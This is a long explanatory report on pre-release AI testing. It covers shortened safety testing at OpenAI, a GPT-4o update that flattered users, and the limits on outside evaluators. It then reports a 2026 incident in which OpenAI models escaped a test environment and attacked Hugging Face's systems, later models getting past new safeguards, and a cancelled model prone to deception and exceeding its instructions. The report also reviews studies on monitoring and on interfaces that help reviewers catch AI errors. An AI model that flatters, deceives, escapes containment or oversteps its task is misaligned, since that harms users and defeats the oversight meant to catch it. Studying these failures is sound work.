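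A release team might do the same with a rule that somebody must read 500 test conversations before each launch. During one rushed release, they read only 100 and nothing goes wrong, so they read 100 the next time, and a new colleague learns that the requirement is 100. In the invented example, a team that stops checking altogether still has a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of releasing five models in a row without a serious defect. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the checks were unnecessary, but to the team it feels like learning from experience. The record may also leave out harm to people who never complain to the company.

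The comparison is limited because a software company can often correct a fault after release, so it can sensibly tolerate some known defects that would be unacceptable in a rocket. The interviews with AI practitioners also don't show a gradual shift, because researchers mostly spoke to each person once. The remark about known issues that nobody will invest in fits Vaughan's account, but it could equally describe a deliberate choice to spend the money elsewhere.

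In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) argues that competition can weaken ethical review at large AI companies while the committees and policies stay in place. He draws on the idea of ethical fading, in which people lose sight of a moral question as they concentrate on other goals. His evidence comes from public documents and reports, so it is weak evidence of what anyone inside those companies was thinking.

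### When customers reward careful testing

Commercial pressure can also give teams a reason to examine their models. A company whose model fails can lose customers, face lawsuits and need an expensive rebuild. Kate, one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. Instead, she offered to help them make a better product, which in her experience everyone could support. Dave often met engineers who feared that his suggestions would make their models less accurate, but he didn't find that they did.

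Customers sometimes ask directly to understand a model. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which explaining models gained support inside a company once its customers wanted it. A data scientist building a model for intensive care told Hong and colleagues that he didn't think doctors would ever want to use it without an explanation. A practitioner working on medical speech software, where one wrong word can reverse the meaning of a report, told van der Maden and colleagues that teams should set up tests before building features, so that the tests are useful throughout.

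These are reasons to expect careful testing to be profitable, but they are not measurements of its profits. Practitioners often use them to persuade managers, so practitioners have some reason to sound confident. Deng and colleagues also report a worry that appealing to profit leads to superficial work, because a company can gain much of the reputation by adopting a tool without acting on the results.

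The market probably works best when customers can see the fault. The team behind the essay-scoring tool first chose its model by the most prominent measure in the research literature, but that model never gave the top mark, a six. Some students rewrote an essay as many as 60 times trying to get one, and the team quickly realised that something was wrong. A patient whom a model wrongly ranks as healthy has no comparable sign that the model has made a mistake.

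Incentives can lead people to examine one kind of error more than another. The head of AI at a bank told Hong and colleagues that the bank's representatives want to grant more loans, so when the model refuses one, they look for an explanation that might help turn the refusal into an approval. A mistaken approval may go unquestioned until the borrower stops paying.

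## What happened to pre-release testing at the largest AI developers?

Researchers have rarely been able to watch one of the largest AI developers prepare a release. Outsiders learn about testing there mainly from journalists' sources and from accounts the companies publish after a failure, and most of this information concerns OpenAI.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time for new models from months to days. The newspaper's eight sources were OpenAI staff and outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but less than a week for o3, which OpenAI was about to launch. One person testing o3 called the change "reckless" and said testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less.

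GPT-4's testers found some worrying abilities only after two months. A test lasting a few days would miss anything that really takes two months to find, although testers given six months may reach the hard questions later than those given a week.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises two other complaints from the sources. The first was that OpenAI had promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models but had reportedly done so only with older, less capable models. In these tests, testers train a model further on specialist data, such as biology, to see what a determined person could get out of it. The second was that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are versions saved before training finishes, and then released something slightly different. A former technical employee called this bad practice. The US and UK AI safety institutes had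 already pointed out the same limitation when they examined OpenAI's o1, warning that an updated version might give different results (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, that automation had made testing more efficient, and that no agreed standard required fine-tuning. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI did not dispute the timetable in its reply as reported.

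Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relied on the Financial Times for the story, so they don't count as further confirmation. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for OpenAI, did provide further confirmation. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time", using only simple software to let the model act as an agent. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, so its results may have understated what o3 could do.

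There had been a similar complaint a year earlier. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, OpenAI completed the safety tests for GPT-4o in one week, and some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date in May 2024. A member of the team responsible confirmed the schedule had been tight but said the team had done the tests.

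OpenAI's entry in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes more than 100 outside red teamers who had access to snapshots of GPT-4o for several months. Some staff have complained that they had a week for testing, but both accounts could be true because red teaming early versions is a different job from running the final catastrophic-risk tests.

### The update that users liked

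The clearest case of a developer trusting good results over a concern came two weeks after the Financial Times report. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes in this update. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but those tests could not show what the changes would do together. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

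| Check before the release | Result | Why it gave little warning |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good | None tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | People may like flattery |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | Sycophancy was not on their list, and some worried more about tone and style |

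OpenAI also had safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as people's emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

The company then had to decide whether to withhold an update with good scores because a few experts had a bad feeling about it. It released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

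A calculation with invented numbers shows why the experts' doubt deserved more weight than the users' approval. Suppose that one update in ten is badly sycophantic, that users approve of 80% of the sound updates and 90% of the sycophantic ones, and that experts feel uneasy about 10% of the sound updates and 50% of the sycophantic ones.

| Evidence | Odds that the update is sycophantic | Probability |
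|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 = 0.111 | 10% |
| Users approve | 0.111 × 90/80 = 0.125 | 11% |
| Users approve and experts feel uneasy | 0.125 × 50/10 = 0.625 | 38% |

In this example, the users' approval slightly raises the probability that the model is sycophantic, because people like flattery. Testing with more users would not help, since it would only measure the same preference more precisely. The experts' unease, though vague, more than triples that probability.

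The result depends on how often experts feel uneasy about sound updates. If they feel uneasy about half of them, their doubt is uninformative and the probability stays at 11%. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers raised doubts about updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't judge how unreasonable the decision was at the time. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, notes that odd models are common during development and that it is hard to pinpoint what is wrong with them. A record of testers' hunches and how they turned out would make future hunches easier to weigh.

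OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, so even a few days' exposure could affect many of them.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. Until then, it had used its tests for deception mostly to track progress. The post-mortem doesn't mention a tight deadline, so it is better evidence about which findings could stop a release than about whether testers had too little time.

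### What outside testers have to work with

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests a model, usually before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with evaluators. Evaluators sign confidentiality agreements and need OpenAI's approval to publish anything about an unreleased model. OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual errors. It offers to pay all evaluators, though some decline, and no payment depends on the findings.

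OpenAI has also given some evaluators versions of a model without its usual safeguards, and access to the model's written reasoning. These can reveal abilities that the finished product would refuse to demonstrate, or signs that a model is underperforming on purpose. The right of approval doesn't show that OpenAI has suppressed anything, and METR was able to publish its complaint about o3. But readers can't tell whether an evaluator softened a criticism before submitting it.

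Some evaluators told Axios that by July 2026 they had only days for work that had previously taken weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said these conditions arise because companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side".

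Sharing a connection to a model can reduce testing time as much as an early launch does. In an invented example, an evaluation has 500 tasks, each task needs ten attempts, and each attempt makes 200 calls to the model, for a total of one million calls. If five organisations equally share a connection that allows 500 calls a minute, each can make 100 a minute, and the evaluation takes almost seven days. One organisation with the whole connection would finish in about 33 hours. An evaluator with a week and a shared connection could complete the test only once, with no time to investigate a strange result or repeat the test after correcting a mistake.

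Harder tests are also expensive. A company asked Chris Canal, who runs the evaluator EquiStamp, for a version of a security test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said information about a single flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000. One developer dismissed the problem and suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, wants outsiders to test models during training as well as before launch. He argues that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, can do harm before its release. The Axios article appeared just after an incident that supported his point.

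### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to. OpenAI staff had received several warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|
| Months earlier | Two employees told executives that monitoring during tests was inadequate |
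| Late May | An internal team saw an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel, and agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 5 July | Security staff opened an incident after an outage, and the evaluations resumed once they had made repairs |
| 8–13 July | Agents prepared and carried out the attack without the company's knowledge |
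| 19–20 July | Another alarm led staff to the agents and then to the connection with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible |

The first row comes from a New York Times investigation published in September, part of which appears in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Times reporters saw the employees' emails. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said the company added no safeguards. The employees spoke anonymously because they didn't have permission to talk to the press.

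OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company took all safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, according to a longer Chinese summary of the investigation, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). He also said that OpenAI had slowed some development and recognised that it needed to improve its safety practices faster.

The other rows come from OpenAI itself. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May. The decision of 27 June comes from the company's longer technical report, as covered in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Several people had each seen part of the problem, but the company had no reliable way to combine their observations or ensure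 that someone stopped the test.

OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The company used it on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the system it had by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That system included improvements based on what the company knew about the incident, so the version available in July might have done worse. Still, the estimate supports the two employees' view that the tests needed better monitoring.

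It is less clear that the release schedule caused the failure. The model mainly responsible was a research model OpenAI never intended to release, though the evaluations also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did release. The company's summary doesn't mention the emails or a launch date. The emails show that executives put speed ahead of the employees' request for monitoring, but the published extracts don't specify what monitoring the employees wanted or whether it would have covered this test.

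OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and published a 91-page report. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That week included most of the attack but none of the ignored warnings from May and June. The best outside evidence is therefore about the models' behaviour, while the account of OpenAI's management comes from OpenAI itself.

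On 27 June, the test continued because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it. OpenAI has since required responders to the most severe alarms to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### A pause and a cancelled release

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. It could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the "critical" level of cyberattack risk in OpenAI's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that several senior safety staff had recently left, including Heidecke, who in 2025 had defended the balance between speed and thoroughness.

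The pause did not solve the problem at once. In late September, the company disclosed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review had found earlier cases nobody had noticed. The company then suspended training of its most advanced models.

A few days later, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

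This is the strongest evidence that testing can still stop a launch at OpenAI, because giving up a planned product costs far more than publishing a promise. The decision also concerned the kind of behaviour that OpenAI had promised, after the sycophancy case, to treat as a reason to block a launch. But it followed two months of bad publicity, so it may not show what the company would do without that pressure. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be making it.

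In November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, according to more than two dozen sources cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Some feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

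The same month, Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had been raising concerns about the company's security practices since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. The article, published by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), relies on five people. It covers security in general, so it supports the claim that staff gave early warnings but not any particular claim about model testing.

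### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

The evidence on other developers is thinner. Anthropic admitted some time pressure in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card described earlier. Mills also reports that Anthropic's alignment lead publicly repeated a warning from its chief executive that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. But in August, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards.

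Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed that their models attacked outside systems during tests. Accounts differ on how similar these incidents were to OpenAI's. 凤凰网's summary of the New York Times article describes models at all three companies as escaping their test environments, while Axios reports that Anthropic's models didn't technically escape, because somebody had given them internet access by mistake. Such a mistake could come from haste, but it could also happen on a relaxed schedule.

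None of these reports covers how long Google or Meta gives its testers, or whether a launch date affected the testing. The 2025 coverage mentions xAI only as a competitor that OpenAI wanted to keep up with, and gives no evidence about xAI's own testing. More cases are known at OpenAI than at the others, perhaps because it was less careful. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, thinks OpenAI's safety measures were especially bad, though he adds that its competitors are not much better. The difference may also reflect how much OpenAI's staff have leaked and how much the company has disclosed.

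### How much leaks and post-mortems can prove

Reporters who have read an email can establish that someone gave a warning and what answer they received, but not how many other warnings managers acted on, because those rarely become news. Worried people are also more likely to contact a journalist. The Financial Times's eight sources and Mills's two dozen show that several people shared the complaints, but they are too selective a sample to estimate what most staff think.

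A company writing a post-mortem has logs and internal messages that no journalist can see. Its admissions of fault are fairly credible because it has little to gain by inventing them, but it is harder to judge what it leaves out. Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the models and included less technical detail than Hugging Face's own report. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI earlier that week, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, which would encourage any company to word its report carefully.

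The best-supported claim is that tests were inadequately monitored, because both the employees and the company describe this, though only the employees connect it with the schedule.

Leaks and post-mortems start from cases where something went wrong, so they can't show whether shorter tests lead to more failures. Finding out would require data from many releases, including rushed ones that caused no harm, on how much testing each model received and which faults appeared later.

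### Is a shorter test always worse?

OpenAI's defence of automation is partly convincing. Software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so a week of testing in 2025 may have contained more tests than a month in 2023. But speed helps only with faults that somebody has written a test for. OpenAI's automated tests did not measure sycophancy, so running them for another month would have produced the same good scores.

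Releasing a model in stages can add evidence that no laboratory test provides. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. The sycophantic update is a fair example of its value, because within days users exposed a fault that the company's tests had missed. This approach works best when users can recognise the fault and the developer can reverse the damage. But a user may not recognise flattery as a fault, and withdrawing an update doesn't undo a decision someone made on the model's advice.

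Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, worried in March 2025 that the company was using staged release to shift the burden of proof. He objected to a rule under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them" and the company otherwise keeps releasing models (Fortune, 2025). Staged release also does not protect against harm during testing, which is when the attack on Hugging Face took place.

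The length of a testing period is a poor measure of how careful the testing was. An evaluator with three days, full access and help from the developer's engineers might learn more than one with three weeks and a usage limit. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in August that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard of safety, instead of adopting a fixed delay. This is sensible, but it leaves the developer to judge how much time is enough while a competitor prepares its own launch.

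Developers can also waste extra time. About six weeks passed between the first sign of trouble in late May and the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had time to stop the tests, but those who could order it did not know what their colleagues had seen.

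## Which interface designs lead people to question an output?

Someone has to doubt an output before anyone can pass on a warning about it. Software design can affect how likely this is, because it determines whether a reviewer sees the model's answer straight away, what appears beside it, and what the reviewer must do before accepting it. Some designs make people think before they can accept an answer, and others make a wrong answer easier to spot.

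### Thinking before the answer appears

A cognitive forcing function is a step in an interface that makes people think before they see or accept an AI output. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor may have to work through a checklist or rule out an alternative before making a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely examine each explanation the AI gives, and instead form a general opinion of how good the AI is.

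In one study, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave good advice on three quarters of the questions. On the rest, it misidentified the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing the wrong ingredient. For example, it might suggest replacing the carrots instead of the rice. Participants who looked at the photograph had a fair chance of noticing the error.

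The experiment included three forcing designs. In one, people gave their own answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their answer. In another, people saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, which gave them time to form a guess. In the third, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button. Other participants either saw the advice and explanation immediately or had no AI.

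| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design found the right ingredient more than three times as often as people who saw the advice at once. They still did much worse than people who had no AI. The experiment found no difference among the three forcing designs, so it doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting.

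Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the forcing designs must have lowered accuracy on the questions the AI got right. The published averages imply that on those questions, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with a forcing design. For someone planning meals, the gain and the loss roughly cancel out. A reviewer looking for faults before a release should usually accept the trade, because missing a bad output may do far more harm than taking a few minutes to double-check a good one.

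People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also liked these designs slightly less on average, though that difference could be due to chance. The people who most liked and trusted the system they were using tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its review software by user ratings could therefore pick the version with which people miss the most errors, much as OpenAI's A/B test favoured a model that flattered people.

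Buçinca and colleagues also found that a forcing design made it easier to find the right ingredient to replace, both for people who enjoy demanding mental work and for those who don't. On the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoy such work clearly improved.

### Making a wrong answer cheap to spot

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, dispute the idea that over-reliance is just how human minds work. They argue that people weigh, not always consciously, the effort of checking an output against what they would gain by checking. On this view, the important quantity is the time and effort a person needs to find out whether an output is right.

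A simplified version of this account fits in one line. A person checks an output when

(chance that the AI is wrong) × (value of catching an error) > (cost of checking)

Suppose an AI is wrong one time in five and a reviewer thinks catching an error is worth 20 minutes of work. Checking an output is then worth four minutes on average, so the reviewer will do it if it takes less than that. If the AI is wrong only one time in 50, checking is worth just 24 seconds. As a model improves, checks have to become quicker, or people will stop making them. The same reasoning could explain why people in the cockpit experiments missed more failures when their automation was consistently reliable.

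To test their account, Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 online workers find the way out of mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. They could check the answer by following the line, without solving the maze.

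The line reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares across, but made no detectable difference in small and medium-sized ones. The account predicts this, because a small maze is so easy to solve that the line saves little work. Written directions such as "left, up, right" described the same route as the line but were tedious to follow, and people who had them accepted as many wrong suggestions as people with no explanation. Paying 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent also reduced over-reliance, which supports the other half of the account.

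In one version, the line turned blue after it went through a wall. The 15 people who tried this version each saw three wrong suggestions, and none of them accepted any. The sample is small, so a true acceptance rate of a few per cent could easily have produced the same result.

The mazes were an unusually favourable test of explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible fault. Many explanations show no such fault when the answer is wrong. A SHAP chart can describe a model perfectly and contain no sign that the data behind the model are wrong, and a language model can write a fluent argument for a false conclusion.

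### Explanations for things that aren't true

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such explanations persuade people. In the study, 589 people rated statements, some of them news headlines, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI, and could then revise their ratings. The feedback labelled the statement true or false, either with or without a reason. The researchers call an explanation deceptive if it argues that a true headline is false or a false one true. They produced the deceptive explanations by having GPT-3, an early language model, complete phrases such as "This is TRUE because".

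The AI's wrong labels changed people's belief in headlines more than its deceptive explanations did. A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest this may be because falsehoods are more novel or emotional. A more ordinary possibility is that honest explanations often agreed with what readers already thought, so their ratings had less reason to change. The researchers did not preregister this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their finding that giving reasons for a wrong label adds to its effect.

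It is hard to say who can resist deceptive explanations. People who did well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not detectably less likely to be misled. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. In a different experiment, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, found that older and more educated people were more sceptical of misleading explanations.

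Whether the reasoning was valid made some difference. Suppose an AI defends the claim that vaccine production is the main cause of climate change by pointing out that factories freeze-dry vaccines. The reason is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanations had a gap of this kind than when the reasoning was valid. Such a gap is perhaps the closest that text comes to an error readers can easily see. But the researchers found no such benefit for true headlines, and a valid argument from false premises has no gap to notice.

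### Asking instead of telling

If people accept an AI's reasons too easily, the AI could ask a question and let them work out the reason themselves. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested this with 204 people, who judged whether statements on socially divisive topics were logically valid. Those who received questions recognised flawed statements better than those who received no help, and better than those who received explanations from a system that was always correct.

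In an invented example, someone claims that coffee must ruin everybody's sleep because a neighbour slept better after giving it up. One response is to explain that one case proves little about people in general. Another is to ask whether what happened to one neighbour must happen to everyone. Readers can accept the explanation without thinking it through, but to answer the question they have to work through the doubtful step themselves.

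The method only works if someone knows which question to ask. The question about coffee is useful because it directs attention to the flaw. A system that misunderstood the problem might direct attention to the wrong place, and in their 2025 paper Danry and colleagues warn that misleading questions could even give people false memories. The experiment also concerned logic, where readers have all the information they need, whereas a question about a chart may require a reviewer to find data that nobody kept.

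In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a more thorough change called "evaluative AI". The person names the possible answers, and the system supplies evidence for and against each. The system makes no recommendation, so a reviewer can't simply accept one. Miller based his argument on how people make decisions and did not test the approach. The tool that Alvarez-Melis and colleagues studied also presented evidence on both sides, but only about a prediction the model had already made.

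### Prompts about an AI's plan

AI assistants often show a plan before they carry out a task, so the user can catch a misunderstanding early. But users may approve the plan without checking it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two prompts that might prevent this. Their 214 online participants reviewed the AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. In three of the tasks, the researchers planted an error in the plan and carried it into the draft. One plan contained a wrong step, one left out a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps.

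One group answered the "Assumptions" prompt by choosing a step and saying what the AI must have assumed when it included that step. A second group answered the "What if" prompt by choosing the most critical step and considering what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both prompts, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

People who answered the Assumptions prompt accepted the fewest faulty outputs, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the What if group, which accepted the most. It was not significant in comparison with people who saw no prompt, which is the comparison a software designer would care about. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the prompt as having "most effectively reduced overreliance". It also reports that the prompt did not add to people's mental load.

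A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the unadjusted results. The paper reports that people with the Assumptions prompt had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback that people without a prompt had, although their unadjusted accuracy was the highest of all the groups. Accuracy also rises on tasks with planted errors in the adjusted analysis but falls in the unadjusted figures. Because both results are reversed, the adjusted analysis may have been predicting wrong answers instead of right ones. If so, it would be good evidence for the prompt. As published, the two analyses don't justify adopting the prompt.

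In this experiment, too, people's opinions did not reliably indicate what worked, since they considered the What if prompt more helpful. Answering both prompts had no detectable benefit. The What if prompt may have done poorly because people can imagine a step failing without asking whether it belongs in the plan, but Ghosh and colleagues did not test that explanation.

### Showing doubt and showing gaps

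A system can also display its uncertainty. In the meal experiment, some of the people who saw the advice immediately also saw a percentage whenever the AI was uncertain. The experiment did not detect that they did any better than people who saw only the explanation. Words may work better than percentages. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that people answering medical questions were less likely to agree with a language model, and more accurate, when its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

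A year later, Kim and colleagues compared other features of a language model's answers. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or the explanations contradicted themselves. Both results fit the verification-cost account, since following a link or noticing a contradiction takes much less work than researching the question. Developers could have software highlight contradictions when they occur.

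Expressions of doubt are useful only if they appear on the outputs that are wrong. A model trained on faulty data can give wrong outputs with high confidence, and a reviewer who has learned to look for low confidence will miss them.

Seamful design deliberately shows users a system's limitations. Seams are mismatches between a system and its use, such as when a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data. Designers usually hide them to make a product feel smooth. Ehsan and colleagues developed a process for finding seams and deciding which ones to show. Practitioners and users who tried it became better at foreseeing harms, but the researchers did not measure whether people catch more errors when an interface shows them the seams.

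In *Sensible AI*, Kaur and colleagues make similar proposals for a doctor using a diagnostic model. The software could show patients with similar symptoms but a different diagnosis, along with the facts the model had treated as unimportant. Members of the care team could each review the diagnosis alone before discussing it, and a doctor who overruled the model would record why. These ideas come from organisations that must be highly reliable, whose staff stay preoccupied with failure and are reluctant to explain away anything unusual. The proposals are reasonable, but Kaur and colleagues do not test them.

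### Three ways to present the spike at 38

These designs would direct a reviewer differently when applied to the census chart from the 2020 study, in which income jumps at exactly age 38. The following are predictions based on the experiments, not results from them.

| Design | What the reviewer does | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first | Draws the expected curve for age, then sees the model's curve on top of it | The reviewer invents a reason for the difference |
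| Cheap check | Sees the number of people of each age directly below the curve | The fault is of a kind that the counts don't reveal |
| Question | Answers "What changes for people between 37 and 39?" | The software asks about the wrong part of the chart, or about every part |

Most people would probably draw income rising through the thirties and forties and falling around retirement. A reviewer who has drawn that can't then glance at the real curve and feel that they expected it. A surprised reviewer still wouldn't know what caused the spike, though, and the 2020 respondents were good at making up explanations. Drawing curves for a model with a dozen inputs would also take 24 minutes, at two minutes each.

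Showing how many people are listed at each age would settle the matter fastest. In the invented dataset used earlier to explain the spike, the alteration left 490 people listed as 38. If every age began with 250 people, 100 of them high earners, then 37 and 39 would each have about 240 left. A bar twice as tall as its neighbours is the kind of visible fault that helped people in the mazes, and it points to the data as the cause. But the designer has to think of showing the counts, and they would give no hint that the data came from 1994.

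The question would make the spike's narrowness harder to ignore. A reviewer might attribute a general rise in income in the late thirties to promotions, but would struggle to explain why people would lose the extra income at 39. Software could generate such questions by looking for abrupt jumps, but reviewers would soon stop reading them if it generated one for every small fluctuation.

An uncertainty display, by contrast, could make this chart more misleading. Software often draws a band around a curve, with the band narrower where there are more data. The altered data contain so many people aged 38 that the band would probably be narrower there, making the false spike look more certain than the curve around it.

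### Should designers add effort or remove it?

Kaur and colleagues concluded from their 2024 experiment with practitioners that tools should require more effort from their users, while Vasconcelos and colleagues want designers to make checking easier. These recommendations can both be right, depending on whether the extra effort helps users check the output.

The reviewer for whom checking an output is worth four minutes will skip a check that takes six. A designer could shorten the check to two minutes, or require three minutes of work before the answer appears, such as writing a rough answer. If that work completes half the check, only three minutes remain, and the reviewer has a reason to finish. But if the three minutes go on menus and clicks, the six-minute check still lies ahead, and the reviewer is more tired. That would explain why the interactive tools in the 2024 experiment were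 demanding but didn't make anyone more accurate.

The 30-second wait in the meal experiment doesn't fit this explanation perfectly. It required no work, yet the researchers found no difference between it and the other forcing designs. Perhaps people studied the photograph because they had nothing else to do. An engineer would probably spend the wait on something else, such as email, so a delay may not have the same effect.

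Forcing people to think also helps only as far as their own ability goes. Without any AI, participants found the right ingredient on the AI's difficult questions 49% of the time, so even a forcing function that always made them ignore its advice would have left about half the answers wrong. This seriously limits reviewers of large language models, which may produce work the reviewers couldn't do unaided. Reviewers need checks that are much easier than the task, such as running a program's tests or opening a cited source. Where no such check exists, as when judging whether an income curve is believable, the best protection may be to form an expectation in advance.

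Neither experiment combined the two approaches. It seems sensible to have a reviewer commit to an expectation and then put a quick check beside the result, but it is unknown whether the benefits add up.

The time that forcing takes also depends on how often it happens. A 30-second pause before each of 500 test conversations would add more than four hours, and a team facing a launch would turn it off. The same pause adds only 30 seconds if it happens once, before a reviewer signs off a whole set of results. Quick checks are better for the hundreds of small judgements, because they save time on each one.

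### Who tried these designs, and for how long?

| Design | Who tried it | Did researchers compare errors caught or accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first, wait or ask | 199 crowd workers | Yes |
| Explanations that are easy to check | 731 crowd workers | Yes |
| Questions instead of explanations | 204 people | Yes |
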